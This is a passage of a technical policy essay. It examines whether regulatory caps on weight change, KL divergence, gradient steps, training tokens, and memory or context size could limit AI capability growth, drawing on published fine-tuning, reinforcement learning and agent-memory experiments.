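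A rule could limit how many weights change rather than which ones. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights. The changes were spread through nearly every grid of weights and had almost the highest possible rank, so they would have exceeded a cap on rank but might not have exceeded a cap on the number of changed weights.

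Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or beat the originals on every test. This suggests that the changes to those weights accounted for the improvement, and that training might greatly improve a model's reasoning without breaking a rule such as "change no more than 30% of the weights".

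But much of this sparsity is due to rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to the 16-bit format and found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate so that more of the changes survived rounding, the sparsity largely disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own training in 32-bit numbers and got models that performed identically but showed no sparsity. Whether an operator meets a cap on changed weights could therefore depend on the number format they choose.

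### From weights to answers

Unlike the learning rate, the straight-line distance between old and new weights reflects how much each weight changed. But it has the same rescaling problem. If w = 10 × v, the distance measured in v is a tenth of the distance measured in w. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, also changes many weights, so the distance can be large even though every answer stays the same.

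The alternative is to compare the answers. KL divergence does this by measuring how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × ln(P(answer) / Q(answer))

KL(P‖Q), measured in nats, is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under P than under Q. If the two models give every answer the same probability, the KL is zero, even if their weights are very different. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are generally different numbers.

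Shenfeld and colleagues tested several measures of how much a model changes to see which best predicts forgetting. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, using many settings. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning reduced performance on old tasks less.

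To find out why, they built a much smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They taught a three-layer network to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each measure of change, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained:

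| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new), on the digit task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old), on the digit task | 0.93 |
| Distance in weights, by the most a change can stretch an input | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activity (straight-line distance) | 0.55 |
| Distance in weights, by the total of all changes | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on how much the network's answers change than on the training method, at least in this small network.

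Language models fit the pattern less closely. In the team's own language-model experiments, R² fell to 0.71, which they attributed to noisy measurements. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across several models and datasets, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another. It had only six data points for each combination of model and task. Distance in weights has not been a better predictor. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of it during training and could not use them to tell the catastrophic runs from the harmless ones.

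All these studies measure how much a model loses, but a limit on capability growth is meant to restrict what it gains, and one can change without the other. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning with a smaller KL, so a cap on KL would favour reinforcement learning, which produces more new skill per nat.

### What three nats can buy

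How much KL does a new skill need? Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, and training makes it succeed every time. The smallest change that achieves this is to discard the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their old proportions, as Shenfeld and colleagues prove. Each right answer becomes 20 times likelier, since the right answers used to share 5% of the probability and now share all of it. The logarithm is the same for every answer the new model gives, so:

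KL(new‖old) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL of an answer equals its length times the average KL per token. The 3 nats are for a whole answer, so over 1,000 tokens they average 0.003 nats per token. If the model were choosing between two equally likely words at every token, this would shift the odds from 50–50 to about 54–46. Someone reading the new answers one word at a time would struggle to notice any difference, although the model has gone from usually failing to never failing.

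The other direction gives a different picture. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) contains a formula for the smallest KL(old‖new) when a model's success rate rises to some level short of certainty. Applying it and its mirror image to a model that starts at 5% gives:

| Success rate after training | KL(new‖old), nats | KL(old‖new), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 99% | 2.91 | 4.18 |
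| 100% | 3.00 | infinite |

KL(old‖new) becomes infinite when the new model is certain of the right answer, because the old model sometimes gave wrong answers that the new one never gives. If a rule capped "KL divergence" without specifying the direction, the operator could choose whichever direction gave the lower value.

The table also shows why KL is the best of these measures. Its KL figures are minimums, so they can serve as guarantees. If KL(new‖old) on these problems is below 0.83 nats, the model cannot have gone from 5% to more than 50%, whatever learning rate, adapter or number format the operator used. None of the measures based on weights can provide such a guarantee, so the "drift bounds" proposed by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would work better if they measured answers rather than weights.

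A tight guarantee requires a strict limit on KL. The proof in *RL Forgets!* uses a general result that an average score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the square root of half the KL. To be sure that no such score on a set of prompts has moved by more than 10 percentage points, a regulator would have to limit the KL on those prompts to 0.02 nats per answer, or 0.00002 nats per token for answers of 1,000 tokens.

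Routine updates would often exceed such a limit. Suppose the internet provider renames a product, and the old assistant would have given the new name with a probability of one in a thousand. Training it to give the new name every time takes a KL of at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on questions that ask for the name. That is more than twice the KL needed to raise a 5% success rate at breaking into networks to 100%. KL depends on how unlikely the new answers were under the old model, and a harmless new fact can be less likely than a dangerous skill the model already partly had.

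The result also depends on which prompts the inspector samples. An update could move the assistant by 3 nats on questions about breaking into networks and leave its other answers unchanged. If one conversation in 10,000 includes such a question, the average KL is 0.0003 nats per answer. A sample of all 2,500 conversations the assistant has in one day has a 78% chance of containing no such question, in which case the measured KL would be zero. The inspector could write questions about network break-ins, but would first have to know to worry about that skill.

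KL divergence isn't really an input either. The operator can penalize it during training, but nobody can tell its final value from the training settings in advance. Measuring it requires both versions of the model and a set of prompts to run them on. An inspector who had these would have most of what they need to test the new version's abilities directly.

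## Gradient steps, training examples and tokens

A cap on gradient steps, examples or tokens limits capability only if a small amount of training produces only small gains. In mathematics, at least, models have improved greatly after little training.

### Three small training runs

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, to imitate the reasoning and answers that Google's Gemini had written for 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Training took five passes through these examples in batches of 16, or 315 gradient steps. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, before the training and 15 afterwards. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, its score rose from 84.0% to 92.6%.

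Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same model on 817 problems with worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% and its MATH-500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. The abstract gives a lower starting AIME score, 6.5%, but that score belongs to a version made worse by fine-tuning on 100,000 problems from another collection. The untouched model's AIME score also differs between papers. Muennighoff and colleagues counted one answer per problem and reported 26.7% in *s1*, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts and reported 16.5%. Measured from the higher figure, the gain in *LIMO* is 30 points instead of 41.

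In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller model. Training on one maths problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. One problem that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it, and the official answer is slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7.

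The phrase "one example" understates the size of this run. The software copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch, and the model attempted each copy eight times. Each round therefore involved 1,024 attempts, along with eight gradient steps. The sail problem produced its best MATH-500 score, 74.0%, after 1,860 rounds, or 14,880 gradient steps and 1.9 million attempts. If an attempt averages 500 tokens, the run processed about 950 million tokens, 40 times as many as *s1*. But most of the gain can come much sooner. A different problem took the model to 64.0% in 20 rounds, or 160 gradient steps, and another took it to 70.6% in 220 rounds.

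The number of training examples also doesn't show how useful they are. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 from 59,000 candidates for quality, difficulty and variety, and the trained model scored 50.0% on AIME. It scored 36.7% when the 1,000 were chosen at random and 26.7%, no better than before training, when they were chosen only for variety. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as much chip time and gave 53.3%, which on 30 problems is too close to 50.0% to count as an improvement. *LIMR* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, with 1,389 well-chosen problems working as well as the full 8,523 or better. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single problem designed to combine several sciences improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than training on larger datasets did.

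### Less than a millionth part, or nearly

The 1,000 examples in *s1* contain 4.7 million tokens, so five passes process 23.5 million. Muennighoff and colleagues say only that the model's pretraining covered trillions of tokens, but Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has given a figure of 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The usual formula then gives:

- fine-tuning: 6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
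- pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The fine-tuning used about one part in 770,000 of the pretraining compute, or 0.00013%. If the pretraining had covered only 1 trillion tokens, the share would still be about 0.002%. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a correction for long passages, which adds a few per cent here. The chip time is also consistent with the estimate. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for 26 minutes, which could have performed at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each.

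MIRI's draft limit on training after pretraining, 10²³ FLOP, would allow some 22,000 runs of this size.

### What the model could already do

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so little training could do so much because the model had already met a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and the fine-tuning only activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same explanation. This is elicitation, bringing out an ability the model already has instead of giving it a new one. The training set in *s1* supports this explanation, because only 53.6% of Gemini's answers in it were correct. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from solutions that were wrong nearly half the time, but it could learn to work at length and check its own steps.

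Ye and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same size and design but poorer mathematical pretraining data, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%. A few hundred examples evidently could not make up for the gaps in the older model's pretraining.

Some of the improvement in the one-example experiments needed no information about mathematics. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained the model only to vary its output more, its MATH-500 score still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%, most of the gain from the full method. They attribute part of the improvement, with one example or with many, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

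In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding only wrong answers by 24.1. Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, as did training on one example.

Shao and colleagues point to the Qwen model's frequent use of Python code in its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. It wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent use of code can therefore explain only about half of the gain from random rewards.

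Researchers disagree about the rest. The training software limits how much each update can change a token's probability, which is called clipping. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping favours whatever the model already tended to do, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes less to this bias and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are. The model may instead have already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

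That makes MATH-500 a poor guide to how much a small update can add to this model. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models in *Spurious Rewards*, the unreliable rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven prominent reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example paper, and concluded that most had reported starting scores well below what the models achieve in a standard test. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model does with suitable prompts and settings.

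These objections reduce the apparent gains from the smallest runs, but they don't fully account for the results of *s1*. A week after releasing their model, Muennighoff and colleagues released a second version, trained on the same 1,000 questions with new solutions. It solved half the problems on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after Qwen2.5 was released, so the pretraining data could not have contained them.

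Elicitation is not reassuring to a regulator either, because an assistant that could solve a problem but never does is safer in practice than one that solves it every time. But elicitation gives developers a chance to find such abilities early. Shao and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained little from further training with nearly any reward, presumably because the earlier training had brought out most of the ability that was easy to elicit. A developer could therefore run a short fine-tuning before release, test the result, and treat the score as an estimate of what later small updates might achieve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes random-reward training for a similar purpose, to estimate how much performance further training could bring out of a model without telling it which answers are right.

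### One attempt or 256

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities, the original model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p each time:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

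*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

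The original models might have been guessing, since random guesses at an AIME answer have a 23% chance of hitting it within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of six AIME problems that the original model solved in under 5% of its attempts, five had at least one sound solution. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test.

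Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. To keep training stable, they penalised KL divergence from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a newer version of the model. If an operator measured KL only against last night's version, a model could drift just as far from the original.

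The two results may be compatible. Yue and colleagues tested mostly shorter runs, such as a programming model trained for 832 steps, and left open whether more training could give a model abilities that its original version lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that it can, if a curriculum sets which problems the model practises on and when. On this view, reinforcement learning first makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and produces new abilities later, if at all. A cap on gradient steps would then restrict the new abilities much more than the early gains.

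Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They had a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model write answers, but substituted the choice of a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the original model to begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained one does, raised accuracy to 13.2%, which is about a third of the gain from training.

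Given 256 attempts, the original and trained models in this experiment solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model's choices are more useful than one would infer from its own score at 256 attempts, but they do not conclude that reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning.

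How much this matters depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone trying to find a flaw in a program on their own computer can run 256 attempts and keep the one that works, so a trained model mainly saves them computing time. Someone attacking a live network may get only one attempt before the defenders notice. For them, raising a 5% success rate to 95% matters as much as a new ability. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues gave the untrained model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, but it never did as well as the trained one.

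Reliability also matters more on longer tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 90%.

### New facts take more text

Training can bring out a skill that a model partly has, but a model working without documents can only get new facts from training text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models at different lengths of reasoning and found that longer reasoning did not help much on tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

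In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated how much information the weights stored. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about half that when each appeared 100 times. A large model that already knows a lot can probably learn a fact from fewer repetitions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

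A cap on training tokens limits how much new knowledge a model can take in. Suppose the internet provider wants its help-desk assistant to memorize a 200,000-token textbook and needs to show it the text 100 times, perhaps in different wordings. That is 20 million tokens, or ten nights at the current 2 million a night. A library of 1,000 such books would take 27 years. Whatever the data, a model also can't learn more facts from a text than the text contains. At the rate of about 1 bit per token that Thinking Machines Lab uses, a night's training could teach the assistant at most 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes.

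It doesn't limit how important the knowledge is. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B, a model the size of the help-desk assistant, could keep up with changes in Wikipedia. The experimenters compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, trained the model on 500 changed facts at a time, and checked whether it still knew facts that had not changed. Reinforcement learning was the most effective way to update the model, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. Methods that also trained the model to stay close to its own earlier answers preserved old knowledge better but struggled to replace outdated facts. For the same number of facts, the results depended heavily on the training method.

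If each fact takes 30 tokens, repeating 500 facts 100 times takes 1.5 million tokens, which would fit into one night on the help desk. Those 500 facts could be a price list or the missing details of a dangerous procedure.

### Who wrote the tokens

A token cap counts all text equally, but models learn much more from some text than from other text. For the second version of their model, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the 1,000 questions and the training procedure but replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 26.7% to 50.0% (8 problems to 15) on the 2025 AIME. Ye and colleagues graded solutions to a single set of 500 problems by the quality of their reasoning. A model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst.

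Training one model on another's output is called distillation. It is efficient because a worked solution shows the student model every intermediate choice. In *s1*, a question and its solution average about 4,700 tokens together, or about 4,700 bits at 1 bit per token. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reinforcement learning provides one bit per attempt, so a model would need thousands of attempts, and therefore millions of tokens, to receive as much information. The comparison is rough, since many of the bits in a solution concern Gemini's wording rather than its mathematics, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

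Distillation also has the strongest evidence of adding new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, it solved more problems than the original model no matter how many attempts were allowed. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for models of this family, so the result does not show that 1,000 would have been enough. The 32-billion-weight version scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, well above *s1*, which suggests that more examples still help when the teacher is strong.

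Much of the work in distillation happens before the student takes its first gradient step. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write solutions to all 59,000 candidate questions, averaging 3,600 tokens each and more than 210 million in total, then kept about 2% of them. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models to discard the easier ones. A cap on the student's training would not cover any of this work or the computing used to train the teachers.

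On the help desk, the provider could pass difficult questions to a stronger model and train the assistant on its replies, without making the nightly run larger by any of the three counts. A rule could ban such data or count it at a higher rate, but an inspector would then need to know who wrote each conversation, which the token count does not show.

### A nightly cap, applied

Suppose the regulator limits the help-desk assistant to 100 gradient steps or 2 million tokens a night. The table shows how long the runs described above would take under each limit if the assistant needed as much training as the models in the experiments. The estimates are based on 500 tokens per attempt for the one-example runs and the provider's usual 40,000 tokens per step for the textbook.

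| Training | Gradient steps | Nights under the step cap | Tokens | Nights under the token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 315 | 4 | 23.5 million | 12 |
| One example, to 64.0% on MATH-500 | 160 | 2 | 10 million | 6 |
| One example, to 74.0% on MATH-500 | 14,880 | 149 | 950 million | 477 |
| Textbook, 100 repetitions | 500 | 5 | 20 million | 10 |

A cap on either gradient steps or tokens would seriously slow the learning of large amounts of knowledge and long reinforcement learning runs, including those that may produce new abilities. The token cap is stronger because developers can't get around it by using larger batches. Neither cap would do much to stop a model from gaining skills it nearly has, changing how it presents its answers, learning a short list of important facts, or learning from a stronger model, all of which can happen within two weeks.

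Lowering the cap would not help, because any monthly limit low enough to rule out a run like *s1* would also rule out the routine training that the regulator wants to permit. The assistant's ordinary updates take 50 steps a night, so they use more steps than *s1* did in a week and as many tokens in 12 nights. Requiring a new test every 300 steps instead would mean testing about once a week, and would trigger a test around the time a run like *s1* finished.

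Instead of waiting ten nights, the provider could put the whole textbook in the assistant's memory store that evening, without taking any gradient steps.

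## Memory store size and context length

A system can also add to its memory store by writing notes for itself. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much language models improve this way while their weights stay frozen. Their experiments provide a way to judge caps on memory store size and context window length, both of which look simple to enforce.

### Learning from notes

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a file of notes that carried over from one problem to the next. For each problem, the model reads the notes and writes an answer. A second prompt then instructs it to judge its own answer and rewrite the notes, keeping methods that look useful and removing ones that look wrong. Nobody tells it which answers were correct. In a second version, the software looks up the three most similar earlier problems, and the model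 updates its notes from these before it answers.

One test was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles by itself and 99% with the second version of the method. Early in the series, it wrote a short Python program that tries every possibility, saved the program in its notes, and reused it for later puzzles.

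The program can try every expression. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, the three gaps between them allow 64 combinations of plus, minus, times and divide, and there are five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions. A Python program that checks them all fits in about 400 bytes. A limit on memory store size low enough to exclude such a program would also exclude nearly everything else.

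Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same opportunity but improved only from 12% to 14%, because it went on doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method. Results on other tests also varied:

| Test | Model | Plain prompt | New instructions, empty notes | With notes (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
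| Filling in missing arithmetic signs | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Engineering questions | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

The method includes general instructions that encourage the model to plan its work and run code. The fourth column shows the results with these instructions but no memory. The instructions account for about half of Claude's improvement on the AIME, and adding the notes lets it solve only four more of the 30 problems in each year. The instructions also account for most of the improvement on the missing-signs problems. The Game of 24 is the clearest case of improvement from the memory itself.

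Suzgun and colleagues found that notes help most when the problems are similar and the model is good enough to find solutions worth saving. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did worse on the 2024 AIME with notes than without. But ability alone wasn't enough, since the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1 gained little, partly because their solutions were too long to make good notes. All these models are now old, and a current one would probably write the puzzle program without notes. The same process could still help a newer model with problems it solves only occasionally.

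### Playbooks and lessons

A model that rewrites its whole notes file after every problem can accidentally lose information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) avoids this by organising the notes as a list of short entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or misled the model. The model attempts a task, works out why the attempt succeeded or failed, and proposes new entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the list and removes duplicates, leaving the rest of the file unchanged.

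They tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and file storage, in which a model writes code to do a user's errands. The average score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. On two financial analysis tests, its average rose from 69.1% to 81.9%.

In those runs, the model had the correct answers to the practice tasks. Without those answers, it still reached 57.2% on AppWorld, because a program that fails usually produces an error message to learn from. One of the financial tests, which involves labelling items in company reports, gives no such feedback. When the model updated its notes during that test without seeing the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. A help desk falls between these two cases, because a customer calling back the next day is an unreliable sign that the first answer was wrong.

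*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system may need to read only a small part of its memory store at once. Its agents browse websites and repair software. After each task, the agent's model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a little more detail. For a new task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds only that task's lessons to the agent's instructions.

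On 684 website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Flash improved from 34.2% to 38.8% and Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. The gains did not require very accurate judging. On the shopping tasks, Flash judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

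Ouyang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the full record of a similar earlier task instead of the lessons from it. This takes much more text but helped less, with success rates of 42.1%, 47.7% and 42.6% on the website tasks. Adding lessons from failed attempts to those from successful ones raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

### When a bigger store does harm

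If the size of a store were a good proxy for capability, systems with more records would perform better. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers clinicians' questions by writing code to search hospital records. The agent started with 100 worked examples, went through 2,392 questions, and looked up the four most similar examples for each one. The experimenters varied what it kept:

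| What the agent kept | Records at the end | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original 100 examples | 100 | 16.9% |
| Everything it did | 2,411 | 13.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 1,881 | 31.4% |
| Only correct answers | 1,012 | 38.9% |
| Only correct answers, with regular deletion of unused or unhelpful ones | 248 | 42.9% |

The largest store gave the worst results, and the best store was about a tenth of its size. Xiong and colleagues explain this by noting that the agent tends to copy. When a new question closely resembles a stored one, the agent gives an answer much like the stored one, even if that answer was wrong. The new mistake then goes into the store and leads to more mistakes.

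A self-driving agent showed the same pattern. It succeeded in 40.5% of cases with 180 fixed examples, 32.5% when it kept every attempt, and 50.9% when it kept only good ones. For a third agent, which detects attacks on networks, keeping every attempt made almost no difference.

The last two rows of the table depend on an answer key, which Xiong and colleagues used to imitate a careful human checker. Few operators have such a key. With a language model as the checker, deleting records shrank the hospital agent's store from 1,881 records to 377 and reduced its accuracy slightly, from 31.4% to 29.5%.

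They also capped the hospital agent's store at 100 records, the number it started with, and had the software delete the least useful record whenever a new one pushed the store over the limit. The agent still did much better than it had with the original 100 examples, because better records replaced worse ones. In the self-driving experiment, raising the cap brought smaller and smaller gains. A regulator who imposed a similar limit might therefore encourage operators to do the pruning that makes memory work well.

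A very strict cap on memory size can hurt performance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Dynamic Cheatsheet method on AppWorld and saw the model replace 18,282 tokens of notes with 122 tokens in a single rewrite. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. AppWorld requires many small facts about how each app works, too many to fit in 122 tokens.

The Game of 24 needs only one program. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that learns how to write its own notes, which ranged from 1,500 tokens for one task to 86,000 for another. The system achieved better results with fewer tokens than earlier methods. A single cap for all tasks would be far too loose for some and very restrictive for others.

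Notes can also fail to carry over between subjects. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared ways of teaching Qwen3-8B three unrelated tasks in a row. Repeatedly rewriting the model's instructions improved its performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared once the instructions had changed to suit biology questions. A playbook like the one Zhang, Hu and colleagues use was slightly more stable, but its performance also declined.

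This limits growth less than it seems to, because old instructions, unlike overwritten weights, are easy to keep. An operator could save a copy for each subject and load the right one. In chains of tasks within the same set of apps, where each task started from the results of the agent's earlier actions, the playbook improved success at every length tested.

### Four hundred bytes or three gigabytes

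The help-desk assistant handles 2 million tokens of conversation a day. At about four bytes per token, a complete log would take up 2.9 gigabytes after a year, seven million times the size of the 400-byte program that solves the Game of 24. If the assistant treated every old conversation as an example to follow, the log might well make it worse. The 10-gigabyte storage limit that Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested would allow more than three years of such logs, or 25 million such programs.

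A large store can still be valuable when it contains the answer to a question and the scaffold can find it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, used a test called BrowseComp-Plus, in which each answer requires facts from several documents in a set of 1,000, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 51% of the questions using a standard search tool that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. OpenCode, a coding agent that also ran on GPT-5 but could write its own searches through the documents as a file, answered 94%. Both agents used the same model and documents, so the 43-point difference came from the scaffold, which a cap on store size does not cover.

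Retrieving or storing more material doesn't always help. Suzgun and colleagues saw no significant gain from retrieving five or seven similar problems instead of three. Poorly chosen examples also sometimes confused GPT-4o on science questions. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's collection of saved skills can grow until it impairs both retrieval and performance. Operators who want a capable system therefore have reasons to keep its memory small even without a limit.

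The regulator would also have to define what counts as part of the memory store. A rule that counted the operator's product manuals, which existed before the assistant, would penalise firms with thorough documentation. If the rule excluded them, the operator could move useful notes into the manuals. The operator could also move a program saved in the notes into the scaffold, as a tool that the assistant calls by name. The store in *ReasoningBank* keeps the full record of each task alongside the lessons, but the agent reads only the lessons. An operator with a store like this could meet a strict cap by deleting the full records, with no loss of performance.

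Notes can also come from another system. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that when a weaker model uses notes written by a stronger one, its method loses 4% to 7% less performance than earlier methods. Suzgun and colleagues had mixed results with these transfers because the smaller model sometimes couldn't apply the strategies. When a transfer works, the assistant could gain in one evening what another system took months to work out, perhaps adding only a few pages to its notes file.

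### How much of a window a model can use

Models often can't use their whole advertised context window well, and how much they can use depends on the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token window, on tasks that require different amounts of work for the same length of text.

The easiest task was to find one phrase hidden in unrelated text. There is only one thing to find however long the text is, and leading models do this reliably with more than a million tokens. A harder task was to classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results, so twice as many lines meant twice as much work. GPT-5 scored 44% on this task at 131,000 tokens, which is less than half its context window.

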